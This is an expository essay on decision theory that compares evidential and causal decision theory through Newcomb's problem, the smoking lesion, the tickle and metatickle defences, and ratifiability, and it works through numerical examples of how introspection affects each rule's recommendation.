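# Introspection and self-observation as evidence in decisions by agents that cannot read their own decision algorithm

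## What an agent can know about itself before it acts

In decision theory, an act can matter both for what it causes and for what it reveals about the agent. Suppose a woman wants to leave work early, and nobody will notice if she does. That morning her manager, who has worked with her for years, decided whom to promote, and he wanted someone diligent. Leaving early cannot change his decision, but it would be slightly bad news, because it would give her some reason to think that she is less diligent and that somebody else was therefore promoted. Does that give her a reason to stay?

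Most agents cannot inspect the computation that produces their choices. The general question behind hers is whether such an agent can learn from its acts what kind of agent it is, and whether that evidence should guide the choice itself. Philosophers have argued over cases like this since 1969, when Robert Nozick published the best known of them, Newcomb's problem. Neal (2026) notes at the start of *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, the latest long attempt to settle the matter, that philosophers still disagree.

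An agent's *decision algorithm* is the procedure that turns its beliefs and desires into a choice. Its *type* is a lasting fact about it, such as its desires or character, that influences what it does. Its *policy* is the pattern of what it would do in each possible situation. The woman's diligence is part of her type. Her policy covers what she would do this Friday, on a Friday before a deadline, and on a Friday when the manager is standing by the door. When she acts once, she directly observes her policy in only one situation, and she has to infer the rest of it and everything about her type.

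### Three kinds of access

An agent would have the most complete access to itself if it could read its own decision algorithm, though people can do nothing like this. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, propose that an agent should treat its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function. An agent that could read this function and compute its outputs would know its whole policy in advance, including what it would do in situations that never arise.

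People can still introspect, which here means learning about themselves from their own desires, beliefs, feelings or deliberation before they act. The woman may notice how strongly she wants to go home, or that she feels guilty at the thought. Introspection is incomplete and can mislead, but it gives people information before they choose.

Self-observation is learning about oneself from one's own acts. An agent can use its past acts as evidence before it chooses, but the act it is considering becomes evidence only once it performs it. Until then, the agent knows only that if it performs the act, it will learn that it is probably of a certain type.

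A commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, an online post about agents that do not know their own desires, illustrates the difference with a story. A kingdom contains good people and evil people, who may not know which they are. A magic sword guides a good person to heroic deeds but afflicts an evil person with extreme itching for life. Someone who imagines carrying the sword and feels a warm glow learns by introspection that they are good, since an evil person would not feel it, and can pick up the sword safely. If a person cannot introspect, and no earlier occasion has arisen on which good and evil people behave differently, the only remaining clue is whether they pick up the sword. The commenter thinks that in a mostly evil kingdom such a person should clearly leave it alone.

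Another commenter had argued the opposite about a case with the same structure. Evil people gain nothing from the sword, so only good people have a motive to take it, and taking it would be excellent evidence of being good. The two commenters agree on all the facts but disagree about whether evidence that comes only with the act may count in favour of the act. Two rival rules of choice express this disagreement as different calculations.

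### The evidential and the causal rule

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act whose performance would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that one should choose the act expected to bring about the best results, ignoring what the act merely indicates. Huttegger (2023), in *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*, sets the two side by side for the simplest case, with two possible acts and two possible states of the world, S₁ and S₂. Write D(A & S) for how desirable the outcome is if the agent does A and the state is S, and P(S | A) for the probability of the state given the act. EDT ranks each act A by

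V(A) = P(S₁ | A) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂ | A) × D(A & S₂)

and CDT ranks it by

U(A) = P(S₁) × D(A & S₁) + P(S₂) × D(A & S₂).

EDT and CDT use the same desirabilities, but EDT weights them by the probabilities of the states given the act, while CDT uses probabilities that don't depend on the act.

Causal decision theory (CDT) can hold the probabilities of states fixed across acts, even when the acts influence the world, because its states describe how results depend on acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and wasted effort if he is going to fail, and so doesn't study. His mistake is to treat passing and failing as the states, when studying can influence which one happens. A suitable state would be "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not." His decision to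 study has no influence on whether that is true, so the fixed probabilities of such states already account for everything studying can achieve.

In *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, Sjölander (2026) writes that EDT evaluates an act by the average utility among agents who in fact perform it, and CDT by the average utility if an outside intervention made every agent perform it. The two averages can differ when a hidden factor affects both the act and the outcome, which statisticians call confounding. Sjölander also objects that decision theorists call their probabilities subjective but use notation that does not separate the agent's model of the world from the world itself. The objection is fair, and it matters here because what an agent knows about itself can enter either formula only through the agent's own probabilities.

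EDT requires an agent to be at least slightly unsure what it will do. The conditional probability P(S | A) is P(S & A) divided by P(A), so it is undefined when P(A) is zero. If an agent read its own algorithm and became certain that it would stay at its desk, it could not use this formula to work out what leaving would indicate. Some philosophers deny that a deliberating agent can assign probabilities to its own acts at all.

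### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. Earlier, a predictor who is good at forecasting such choices put the million in the opaque box if he expected the agent to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected the agent to take both.

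| | Opaque box empty | Opaque box full |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes | $1,000 | $1,001,000 |

Huttegger supposes that the agent gives the full box a probability of 0.9 if it takes one box and 0.1 if it takes both. Then

V(one box) = 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000

V(both boxes) = 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 101,000

and EDT takes one box by a wide margin. For CDT the million is already there or it is not. Let p be the agent's probability that it is there, whatever that may be. One box is worth 1,000,000 × p, and both boxes are worth 1,000,000 × p + 1,000. CDT takes both, and it does not need to know p.

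The two rules clash even when the predictor is only slightly better than chance. If the predictor is equally accurate whichever choice the agent makes, EDT favours taking one box with these prizes once that accuracy exceeds 50.05 per cent. Building on this, Neal describes predictors who use only statistical patterns of a kind that very probably exist, so that the problem could in principle happen to somebody, and he argues that in every such case a sensible person takes both boxes. He makes an exception for a nearly perfect predictor. He thinks such a predictor would have to simulate the agent's thoughts, so the agent could not tell whether it was the original or the simulation, and CDT too would favour taking one box.

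The main argument for taking one box is that people who do so get richer. According to the Stanford entry, causal decision theorists answer that the set-up rewards irrationality, and that anyone who wins the million would have had a thousand dollars more by taking both boxes. They can still concede that someone who expects to meet the predictor has good reason to cultivate a disposition to take one box, since that disposition prompts the favourable prediction. On this view, it is rational to make oneself a one-boxer beforehand but irrational to take only one box once the predictor has filled them. This concession doesn't help an agent who is already in front of the boxes and wondering whether it is a one-boxer or a two-boxer.

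### When self-knowledge makes the two rules agree

So far the agent has known nothing about itself that bears on the prediction. If it does know something relevant, we need the idea of *screening off*, a term from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach. One fact screens off a second from a third when, once the first is known, the second gives no further information about the third.

In the standard illustration, a falling barometer is good evidence that a storm is coming, although the barometer has no effect on the weather. A drop in air pressure causes both the falling mercury and the storm. Somebody who already knows that the pressure has dropped learns nothing more about the storm by looking at the barometer. If the barometer is broken and the mercury does not move, the storm is just as likely.

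The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) assigns probabilities to Reichenbach's example of a theatre troupe whose two leads usually eat together. The food is bad on one night in ten. Each lead falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, so the leading man's overall probability of being ill is 0.17. Learning that the leading lady is ill should raise that estimate to about 0.43. But if someone already knows the food was bad, their estimate is 0.8, and learning that she is ill doesn't change it.

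Now let the second fact be the agent's own act and the third be the state of the world. If the agent already knows some fact K that screens off the state from the act, then for each act A

P(S₁ | A & K) = P(S₁ | K),

and likewise for S₂. An agent who knows K uses probabilities that take K into account in both formulas. Put the right-hand side in place of the left in the formula for V(A), and what comes out is the formula for U(A), term by term. The two rules then give every act the same value, so they must recommend the same one.

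Huttegger's illustration is a tickle in the left little finger that the agent feels if the million is in the box and does not feel otherwise. An agent with the tickle knows that the box is full. EDT values one box at 1,000,000 dollars and both at 1,001,000, and it takes both. Without the tickle the values are 0 and 1,000, and it takes both again. Nothing in the EDT rule has changed; the act has simply stopped being news. (The claim that introspection supplies a sign that does this work in ordinary cases is the tickle defence of EDT.)

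With these prizes, EDT recommends taking both boxes only if self-knowledge removes almost all of the gap between the probability of a full box given one-boxing and its probability given two-boxing. Under EDT, the advantage of taking one box is a million dollars times this gap, minus a thousand dollars, so the gap must fall below 0.001. In Huttegger's numbers the gap is 0.8. Self-knowledge that removed nine tenths of it would leave 0.08, and EDT would still favor one box by 79,000 dollars.

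Neal defines Newcomb's problem so that the agent lacks such knowledge. He requires that nothing the agent knows while deliberating should shift the probability R that the prediction is correct given the act. What it knows might include a hatred of its old decision theory course and a first inclination to take one box. Given everything the agent knows, the probability of a full box is R if it takes one box and 1 − R if it takes both. If that knowledge screened off the prediction from the act, the two probabilities would be equal, so R would be one half and the predictor would do no better than chance. An agent whose self-knowledge does screen off the prediction is therefore not facing Newcomb's problem in Neal's sense, even if the room and the boxes look the same.

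So the kinds of access an agent has to itself matter a good deal. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* suggests it is plausible that EDT and CDT would coincide for an ideal agent that could take account of every input to its own decision process, and that CDT is useful because it corrects for the inputs that real agents cannot see. Introspection reveals some of those inputs, and a record of past acts can stand in for others. The act under consideration cannot stand in for them, because its evidence is what needs to be screened off.

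The woman at her desk may be better placed than the agent with the boxes, because a free afternoon can be worth a fair amount compared with a small change in her odds of promotion. If she has long observed her own working habits and remembers them honestly, leaving early one Friday gives her almost no new evidence about her diligence. EDT then permits her to go home, provided the manager judged only the diligence she remembers. A new recruit who has little idea how hard-working she is, and whose manager is an unusually good judge of character, would learn more from leaving early, and EDT might require her to stay until five.

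## The smoking lesion: noticing the urge before deciding

The woman at her desk had years of memories when she judged her own diligence. Other agents may have only what they feel just before they choose, such as a craving. The smoking lesion, which grew out of a real dispute about cigarettes, is the standard test of whether such a feeling is enough evidence.

### Fisher's hypothesis and Solomon's problem

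By the 1950s it was widely known that smokers got lung cancer much more often than other people. R. A. Fisher, a British statistician, denied that this settled what caused the cancer. In *Alleged Dangers of Cigarette-Smoking* (1957), he suggested that an early stage of cancer might make people want to smoke, or that a person's genes might influence both smoking and cancer. *The Case Against the Cigarette*, an article from the time of the dispute, gives "self-selection" as one name for the idea of a common cause, since people prone to cancer would be sorting themselves into the group that smokes.

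Fisher looked to twins for evidence that genes influence smoking, since identical twins should then have more similar habits than fraternal twins. In *Lung Cancer and Cigarettes* (1958), he reported that among pairs of German men, 24 per cent of the identical pairs and 51 per cent of the fraternal pairs had distinctly different smoking habits. A critic suggested that identical twins might simply copy each other. In *Cancer and Smoking* (1958), Fisher replied that 23 of 27 pairs of identical sisters who had lived apart since birth or soon after had similar habits.

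The evidence from twins supported at most half of the hypothesis, that genes influence smoking. It gave no reason to think that the same genes cause lung cancer. Fisher was wrong about the cancer, and a blog post called *How can a top scientist be so confidently wrong?* (2022) suggests that his conservative politics may partly explain why. His error doesn't matter for decision theory, as long as somebody could believe him. His view that people might choose their smoking habits because of their "temperaments and dispositions" does matter, since a person can sometimes notice her own temperament.

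In the philosophers' version, Susan is deciding whether to smoke. She is certain that smoking does not cause cancer, and that a lesion, a patch of abnormal tissue, tends to cause both smoking and cancer. Smokers get cancer no more often than non-smokers, both among people with the lesion and among people without it. Susan does not know whether she has the lesion. She would enjoy smoking, and would prefer to smoke whether or not she gets cancer. The question is whether she should smoke.

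CDT recommends smoking, since it makes the agent's life a little better and does no harm. EDT seems to recommend abstaining. In the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Schwarz assigns smoking a value of 1 and cancer a value of −10, and supposes that the agent's probability of cancer is 0.8 if she smokes and 0.2 if she doesn't. The evidential value of smoking is then −7 and that of abstaining is −2. Schwarz points out that this result is odd, because tobacco companies promoted the genetic story on the assumption that people who believed it would keep smoking, yet EDT apparently recommends that those people quit. He asks what point there would be in making one's life worse merely to suppress a piece of evidence.

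Philosophers had been discussing a royal version of the problem since the 1970s. Gibbard and Harper (1978), in *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility*, a paper that Gibbard and Harper had already circulated in January 1976, imagine King Solomon wanting to send for another man's wife. Solomon knows that kings without charisma often do such things and often lose their thrones, while charismatic kings rarely do either. Sending for the woman would not provoke a revolt, because a lack of charisma separately makes both the affair and the revolt more likely. Solomon doesn't know whether he has charisma. If he cares enough about his throne, EDT seems to tell him to leave her alone, and CDT tells him to send for her. (A puzzled commenter on *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon’s Problem?* points out that in the Bible it was David who sent for another man's wife, and that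 Solomon was their son.)

Readers who find it hard to forget that real cigarettes are dangerous may prefer the philosopher Huw Price's example of a chocolate lover with migraines, which *Egan and Agents* discusses. Doctors discover that a bodily state that precedes a migraine makes people eat chocolate and later gives them the headache, so the chocolate doesn't cause the migraine. Price calls this good news for the chocolate lover, who now has no reason to give up chocolate, and most people would probably agree. If EDT really implied that the chocolate lover should abstain, that would count heavily against it.

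### The tickle defence

Defenders of EDT reply that the case doesn't specify how the lesion causes smoking. Suppose it does so by causing an urge to smoke. If Susan feels the urge, she already has evidence that she has the lesion, and Schwarz explains that acting on the urge would give her no more. If she doesn't feel the urge, she has evidence that she doesn't have the lesion, and smoking wouldn't change that. The urge screens off the lesion from the act, so EDT recommends smoking in both situations.

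This is the tickle defence in its simple form. A *tickle* is a feeling that the agent can notice before choosing, and it is a sign of the hidden cause that also influences the choice. Armendt (1988), in *Impartiality and Causal Decision Theory*, lists the assumptions behind such a defence: a rational agent's choices depend only on its beliefs, desires and deliberation, the agent knows this, and it is fully aware, or aware enough, of all three.

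Some numbers, invented for illustration, make the defence easier to assess. Half of all people have the lesion. Everyone who has it gets cancer, and nobody else does. The urge occurs in 90 per cent of people with the lesion and 10 per cent of people without it. People smoke with probability 0.8 if they have the urge and 0.2 if they don't. The lesion affects who smokes only through the urge. Smoking has a utility of 10 for everyone, with or without the urge, and cancer has a utility of −100.

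Suppose first that Susan cannot introspect at all. To find out what smoking would indicate, she works out how often each group smokes:

P(smoke | lesion) = 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74

P(smoke | no lesion) = 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26

Since the two groups are the same size, 74 per cent of smokers have the lesion, and so do 26 per cent of abstainers. Therefore

V(smoke) = 10 − 0.74 × 100 = −64

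V(abstain) = −0.26 × 100 = −26

and EDT abstains.

Now suppose that Susan can introspect perfectly and notices the urge. Among people with the urge, 90 per cent have the lesion. Whether one of these people smokes depends on nothing further that is connected with the lesion, so the figure is 90 per cent for those who smoke and for those who abstain:

V(smoke | urge) = 10 − 0.9 × 100 = −80

V(abstain | urge) = −0.9 × 100 = −90

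If Susan follows EDT and notices the urge, she smokes. She also smokes if she notices that she has no urge, because the lesion then has a probability of 0.1 whatever she chooses, and smoking is worth 0 while abstaining is worth −10. The urge is very bad news, but Susan receives it before she chooses, and abstaining doesn't make the lesion less likely.

CDT gives the same advice whatever she feels. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Howard Sobel concluded that even when EDT recommends the right act, it does not do so for the right reasons.

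A calculation gives some support to his complaint. Suppose Susan has not yet noticed whether she has the urge and can choose whether to examine her feelings. If she does, she expects to find the urge with probability one half, and she will then smoke either way. Examining her feelings is therefore worth 0.5 × (−80) + 0.5 × 0 = −40, while EDT values abstaining without examining them at −26. Provided that the decision to look is not itself a sign of the lesion, EDT would have her accept a loss of up to 14 to stay ignorant of her own feelings. Schwarz sets an exercise on the same oddity in Newcomb's problem, where EDT recommends paying £100,000 to stop the predictor from revealing what is in the box. The tickle defence therefore works best if Susan can't help noticing the urge before she can choose whether to look, which is often true of strong cravings but may not be true of mild ones.

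### How accurate introspection has to be

Susan's introspection may also be wrong. She might mistake boredom for an urge to smoke, or have smoked for so long that she no longer feels a distinct urge. Suppose introspection gives her a report, either "urge" or "no urge", that is right 80 per cent of the time whether or not she has the urge. Suppose also that, as before, whether she smokes depends on her actual urge and not on the report.

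Her report is "urge". Since half of all people have the urge, she now gives herself a probability of 0.8 of having it. But people with the urge smoke four times as often as people without it, so her own act would still tell her something about whether the report was right:

P(urge | report, smoke) = (0.8 × 0.8) / (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

P(urge | report, abstain) = (0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8) = 0.16 / 0.32 = 0.5

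If she smoked, she would be nearly certain that she had the urge. If she abstained, she would be only as confident that she had it as she was before the report, because abstaining would be exactly as strong evidence against the urge as the report was for it.

The lesion has probability 0.9 if she has the urge and 0.1 if she doesn't, so if the urge has probability u, the lesion has probability 0.1 + 0.8u. The probability of a lesion is then 0.85 if she smokes and 0.5 if she abstains. Smoking is worth about 10 − 85 = −75 and abstaining is worth −50, so she again abstains under EDT.

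To find out how accurate the report has to be, let r be the probability that it is right. The same steps give

P(urge | report, smoke) = 4r / (1 + 3r)

P(urge | report, abstain) = r / (4 − 3r)

and the gap between them is

15r(1 − r) / (4 + 9r(1 − r)).

Multiplying this gap in the probability of the urge by 0.8 gives the gap in the probability of the lesion, and multiplying that by 100 gives the difference in expected harm. EDT smokes only if this difference is less than 10, the value of smoking. So the gap in the probability of the urge must be below 0.125, which requires r(1 − r) to be below 4/111, or about 0.036. If the report is right more often than wrong, r must be above about 0.963.

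| How often the report is right | Lesion if she smokes | Lesion if she abstains | Value of smoking | Value of abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no information) | 0.74 | 0.26 | −64 | −26 |
| 80% | 0.85 | 0.50 | −75 | −50 |
| 90% | 0.88 | 0.65 | −78 | −65 |
| 97% | 0.89 | 0.81 | −79 | −81 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 | −80 | −90 |

The threshold is the same after a report of no urge, because swapping r and 1 − r leaves the gap unchanged. But it depends on the stakes. If smoking were worth 40 instead of 10, a report that is right about 75 per cent of the time would be enough.

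A defender of EDT could say that Susan can ask herself again after lunch. If each report is right 80 per cent of the time, two reports of an urge would raise her probability of having it to about 0.94, which is still too low, and three would raise it to about 0.985, which is enough. But these figures assume that the reports go wrong independently. If Susan mistakes boredom for an urge before lunch and is still bored afterwards, the second report adds very little evidence.

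Being "aware enough", as Armendt's list requires, can therefore be demanding. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes a more general worry to David Lewis and John Pollock: some agents don't know their own beliefs and desires, or don't choose on the basis of them, and a theory of rational choice should give these agents good advice too. At 80 per cent Susan is such an agent, and she doesn't seem especially strange. An evidential decision theorist could reply that she is right to abstain, because smoking would be bad news for someone who introspects so poorly, but this reply gives up the claim that the tickle defence was meant to secure, that EDT agrees with the common verdict on the case.

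### Through desire, through judgement, or straight to the hand

So far the lesion has worked by causing an urge, but the description of the case doesn't require this. A commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* argues that EDT gives no definite answer until the details are specified. The commenter thinks it reasonable to assume that the lesion affects smoking only through Susan's preferences, and that she knows her preferences. Under these assumptions, EDT recommends that she smoke.

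When the lesion works through desire, the tickle defence applies as long as Susan can read the desire accurately enough. It also applies when the lesion works through belief, for example by making people overestimate how relaxing cigarettes are. She could notice that she expects a cigarette to be very relaxing and take this into account before choosing.

A lesion might instead affect judgement. Suppose two people have the same beliefs and desires, but one has a lesion that makes her more inclined to conclude that she may as well smoke. If both introspected before deliberating, they would find the same things. They would differ only in their conclusions, so the evidence about the lesion would arrive only with the choice itself. She could notice a tickle beforehand only if the faulty judgement showed early, for example as a suspicious eagerness to accept any argument for smoking.

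The philosopher Paul Horwich made an objection of this kind, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. An agent may know that her choice comes from her beliefs and desires and still not know the mechanism that turns them into a choice. She may even doubt that she maximizes expected utility. Her choice could then tell her something about that mechanism which her beliefs and desires did not. (More elaborate versions of the defence try to meet this objection with a metatickle, which is knowledge of one's own current beliefs and desires in the role of a tickle.)

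Solomon's problem may belong here too, since nothing in the story requires charisma to involve a feeling. Charismatic and uncharismatic kings might want the woman equally and differ only in whether they think it acceptable to send for her. If so, Solomon would learn nothing about his charisma by examining his desire.

The lesion might also bypass deliberation and move the hand directly. Susan would decide not to smoke and then watch her hand light a cigarette. She would feel no tickle beforehand, so the tickle defence would not apply. But this may not be a decision problem. A commenter on *Chocolate Ice Cream After All* says of a similar game that someone whose gene dooms them to choose B never had the option of choosing A.

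But the lesion might override people's decisions only some of the time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it makes half of the people who have it smoke regardless of what they decided, and that everyone else does what they decided. Susan thinks she is equally likely to decide either way, and the lesion has no effect on her decision. She would then smoke with probability 0.75 if she has the lesion and 0.5 if she does not. The probability that she has the lesion is therefore 0.6 given that she smokes and one third given that she abstains. EDT applied to these acts values smoking at −50 and abstaining at about −33, so it recommends abstaining.

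The result changes if we apply EDT to her decision instead of the movement of her hand. Her decision is not evidence of the lesion, whose probability stays at 0.5 either way. Deciding to smoke is worth 10 − 50 = −40. Deciding to abstain is worth 2.5 − 50 = −47.5, where the 2.5 comes from the one chance in four that her hand will light a cigarette anyway and she will enjoy it. EDT now gives the right recommendation, deciding to smoke, without any introspection. Her decision also seems the better description of what is up to her, and Armendt leaves room for this by allowing that a rational agent's choices need not fully settle what the agent does. Applying EDT to the decision does not help if the lesion works through judgement, because the decision itself is then evidence of the lesion.

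### Where does the correlation come from?

Some critics think the case is ill-posed because its statistics cannot describe people who follow the advice it attributes to EDT. In the version where the lesion causes an urge, people who don't notice their urge and reason by EDT from the published figures all abstain. If everybody does this, nobody smokes, and smoking can't be correlated with cancer. If a few people smoke through slips unrelated to the urge or the lesion, half of them will have the lesion, the same proportion as among everyone else, so there is still no correlation. Smoking is then worth −40 and abstaining −50, so EDT recommends smoking.

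Universal smoking is more stable. If everyone smokes except a few people who abstain by accident, half of each group has the lesion, and EDT keeps recommending smoking. So in a world where everyone is known to reason this way, EDT agrees with CDT even though nobody has introspected.

One commenter under *Preferences:decision theory :: data:code* puts the charge more bluntly, using a version of the case with chewing gum in place of cigarettes. The commenter asks whether EDT or the agent's genes determine the decision to chew, and insists on one or the other. Another replies that it can be both, because one cause does not exclude another. That reply seems right but incomplete. Genes could influence a decision by supplying the desires that EDT takes into account, or by affecting whether the agent uses EDT at all. But if Susan's desires and decision algorithm are both fixed, and she does what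 she decides to do, the lesion has no remaining way to influence whether she smokes.

The natural answer to the charge is that the statistics come from other people. Most smokers never calculate an expected utility. They smoke because they feel like it or because their friends do, and a lesion that makes people feel like smoking will be more common among smokers. A study of such people can find a strong correlation, and Susan can read it and wonder what to do, without any incoherence.

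It does raise the question of whether the study applies to her. If she chooses by a calculation that would come out the same with or without the urge, her smoking would not be a sign of the urge, even if it was one in the people studied. A commenter on *Does Evidential Decision Theory really fail Solomon’s Problem?* raises a similar doubt by asking whether hearing a convincing argument for sending for the woman would change whether the king had always been charismatic. It wouldn't, and if the argument would have convinced any king, this king's acting on it isn't even evidence about his charisma.

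Susan may not be sure that her calculation determines her choice, though. People often do what they feel like doing and find the reasons afterwards. Let q be her probability that her choice will follow the urge, as other people's choices do. Otherwise her choice will be independent of the urge, and as far as she can tell she is then equally likely to smoke or abstain. Without introspection, the probability that she has the lesion is 0.5 + 0.24q if she smokes and 0.5 − 0.24q if she abstains. The difference of 0.48q adds 48q to the expected harm of smoking. EDT recommends smoking if 48q is less than 10, so q must be below about 0.21. If she thinks there is a one-in-three chance that she is merely rationalizing, EDT still recommends abstaining.

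Susan therefore needs more specific information than the study provides. Among people who felt what she feels and reasoned as she reasons, she needs to know how often the lesion occurs in those who went on to smoke and in those who did not. If the two rates were the same, smoking would be permissible under EDT. Nobody in the story has collected these rates, and her beliefs about them depend on how she thinks the lesion works.

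Some versions of the case are designed to make the figures differ. The commenter on *Smoking lesion as a counterexample to CDT* also imagines an evil predictor who examines Susan as an embryo and gives her the lesion if he foresees that she will smoke. The correlation could then hold among careful reasoners as well as careless ones, because he may have foreseen their reasoning too. Noticing an urge would help Susan only to the extent that she could infer from it what he had foreseen. Adding the predictor turns the case into Newcomb's problem, with cancer in place of the empty box. *Smoking Lesion Steelman* repairs the case without a predictor, by using agents who can learn their desires only from their actions.

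## Newcomb's problem: an agent that learns from its own deliberation

Susan could look for a craving, but an agent in Newcomb's problem has no such feeling to look for, because nothing in the problem suggests that people about to take one box feel any different from people about to take both. For self-knowledge to make EDT recommend both boxes, the agent has to know something else about itself before it chooses.

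In the early 1980s the philosopher Ellery Eells argued that it would be enough for the agent to know its own current beliefs and desires. This knowledge, called the metatickle, need not feel like anything. An agent has it if it knows, for example, how much it wants the money, how reliable it thinks the predictor is, and how likely it thinks the million is to be there.

### Eells's argument

Eells assumed that the predictor succeeds because something about the agent influenced the prediction and also influences the choice. This common cause, C, might be a trusting temperament that the predictor noticed years ago. Huttegger quotes the most important premise, that a common cause makes a rational person act only by giving that person beliefs and desires that make the act look best. A trusting temperament can therefore lead the agent to take one box only through beliefs or desires that make one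 box look better. Eells also assumed that the agent believes C affects its choice only in this way, and that it knows what its beliefs and desires are.

Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires, A the act of taking one box, and M the statement that the million is in the opaque box. Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, writes the argument out in steps. If C works only through beliefs and desires, then among agents who share the same T, those with C take one box exactly as often as those without it:

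P(A | T & C) = P(A | T & not-C).

Independence runs in both directions, so once the agent knows T, its act says nothing about C:

P(C | A & T) = P(C | T).

To get from the cause to the money, we need one more assumption, which is that the act and the prediction have no connection except through C. Then P(M | C & A & T) = P(M | C & T), and likewise for not-C. Averaging over the two possibilities gives

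P(M | A & T) = P(M | C & T) × P(C | T) + P(M | not-C & T) × P(not-C | T) = P(M | T).

The same holds for taking both boxes. T therefore screens off the million from the act, so the agent should take both boxes under EDT as well as CDT.

The argument is more general than the simple tickle defence, which works only if the lesion acts through Susan's particular urge. T covers all of the agent's beliefs and desires, so the agent doesn't have to know what C is or which desire it affects.

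The premise that the agent knows T is open to doubt, since people are often unsure what they want. Huttegger defends it with a remark by the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who found it hard to see how anyone could act on beliefs without having access to them. Stalnaker added that this access need not be conscious, because people can have unconscious beliefs about their unconscious beliefs. He seems right that acting on beliefs requires some minimal access to them. But Eells's argument requires very precise self-knowledge, because EDT keeps recommending one box until self-knowledge has removed almost all of the evidence the act provides.

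C might affect how the agent reasons. The smoking lesion raised the same problem when it worked through judgement. Khan reports Eells's answer, which is that the agent believes that whatever made it rational, such as its training and genes, will overwhelm any influence of C on its reasoning. This belief is reasonable in the lesion case but less so in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor might forecast choices by finding out whether people reason by EDT or by CDT.

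The agent could add its own decision rule to T. But its beliefs, desires and decision rule may together determine its choice. If the agent worked out that choice, it would give the other act a probability of zero, and EDT could no longer evaluate that act. So T has to contain nearly everything that influences the choice and still leave the agent slightly unsure what it will choose.

### Jeffrey's version and ratifiable acts

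It is also unclear which beliefs T describes. Suppose the agent begins with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and notices that these favour one box. By Eells's argument, noticing this should stop its act from giving it new evidence, and EDT should now favour both boxes. But then the agent's beliefs have changed. T described the old ones, and the agent is about to act on new ones it has not yet noticed.

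Richard Jeffrey, who developed EDT in his book *The Logic of Decision*, held that the beliefs that count are those the agent has when deliberation ends. At the start of deliberation, the agent's acts give it evidence about the prediction. By the end, it is almost certain what it will do and has already drawn whatever conclusions about the prediction follow from that, so performing the act gives it almost no further evidence. This version of the argument has no premise about a common cause.

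Jeffrey also proposed a change to EDT itself. Skyrms (1990) explains in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision* that cases like Newcomb's problem had convinced Jeffrey that the act with the highest evidential value is not always the one worth choosing. Jeffrey proposed that one should instead choose "for the person you expect to be when you have chosen," which means choosing a *ratifiable* act, one that still looks best on the assumption that one has decided on it.

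To state this exactly, we have to separate deciding on an act from performing it, since an agent can decide on one box and then, through some accident, take both. Sobel (1986), in *Metatickles and Ratificationism*, writes A\* for the decision to do A. The act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

V(A | A\*) ≥ V(B | A\*).

Suppose the agent's act gives it no further evidence about the prediction once it knows its decision. If it has decided on one box, the million is there with probability 0.9, even if it then takes both by accident. If it has decided on both, the probability is 0.1 whatever it does.

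| | Value of taking one box | Value of taking both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Having decided on one box | $900,000 | $901,000 |
| Having decided on both boxes | $100,000 | $101,000 |

An agent that has decided to take one box would do better to take both, so taking one box is not ratifiable. The encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* describes the resulting two-stage rule: the agent first discards the acts that are not ratifiable, then chooses the best of those that remain. In Newcomb's problem, the rule selects taking both boxes because that is the only ratifiable act.

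This result depends on the assumption that the decision screens off the prediction from the act. Bas van Fraassen suggested a case in which that assumption fails. Two prisoners who think alike must each decide whether to confess, and whatever would make one of them act against his decision would probably make the other do so too. So even after a prisoner has decided, his act is still evidence about what the other does. Sobel thinks this case is possible but far-fetched, because if one prisoner had a stroke that stopped him from confessing, the other would be very unlikely to have one at the same moment.

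The corresponding version of Newcomb's problem is easier to believe, because it requires only a predictor who forecasts which boxes the agent will actually take, even by accident. If the agent decides on one box and then accidentally takes both, the predictor will probably have foreseen it. Taking one box is then worth $900,000 and taking both is worth $101,000, whatever the agent decided, so taking one box is ratifiable and taking both is not. By 1983 Jeffrey had given up the claim that ratifiability handles all such cases.

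### Skyrms's objection: deliberation can get stuck

Eells and Jeffrey described what the agent would know when it finished deliberating, but neither had shown that an agent following EDT would reach that knowledge. In 1982 Skyrms tried to work out where such an agent's deliberation would lead. Huttegger sets out the model.

Let p be the agent's probability that it will take both boxes. At each step of deliberation, the agent compares the evidential values of the two acts and becomes more confident that it will choose the one that currently looks better. Because its choice is evidence about the prediction, this new confidence changes its probability that the million is there. The agent then compares the acts again. Under Skyrms's law of motion, p rises while taking both boxes has the higher evidential value, falls while taking one box does, and stays the same when they tie.

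As before, the advantage of taking one box is a million dollars times the gap P(M | one box) − P(M | both boxes), minus a thousand dollars. The acts therefore tie when the gap is 0.001. In Khan's general formula, they tie when the gap equals the sum in the transparent box divided by the difference between the two amounts the opaque box might hold.

If deliberation leaves the gap fixed at 0.8, one box always looks better, and p falls towards zero. But such an agent would learn only about its acts while it deliberates, and the metatickle was supposed to give it evidence about its beliefs and desires too.

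So Skyrms assumed, in Eells and Jeffrey's favor, that the gap shrinks continuously to zero as the agent becomes certain of either choice. Both had described the end of deliberation in roughly these terms. Eells wrote that at the moment of choice the agent's probability for an act will be very close to one or zero.

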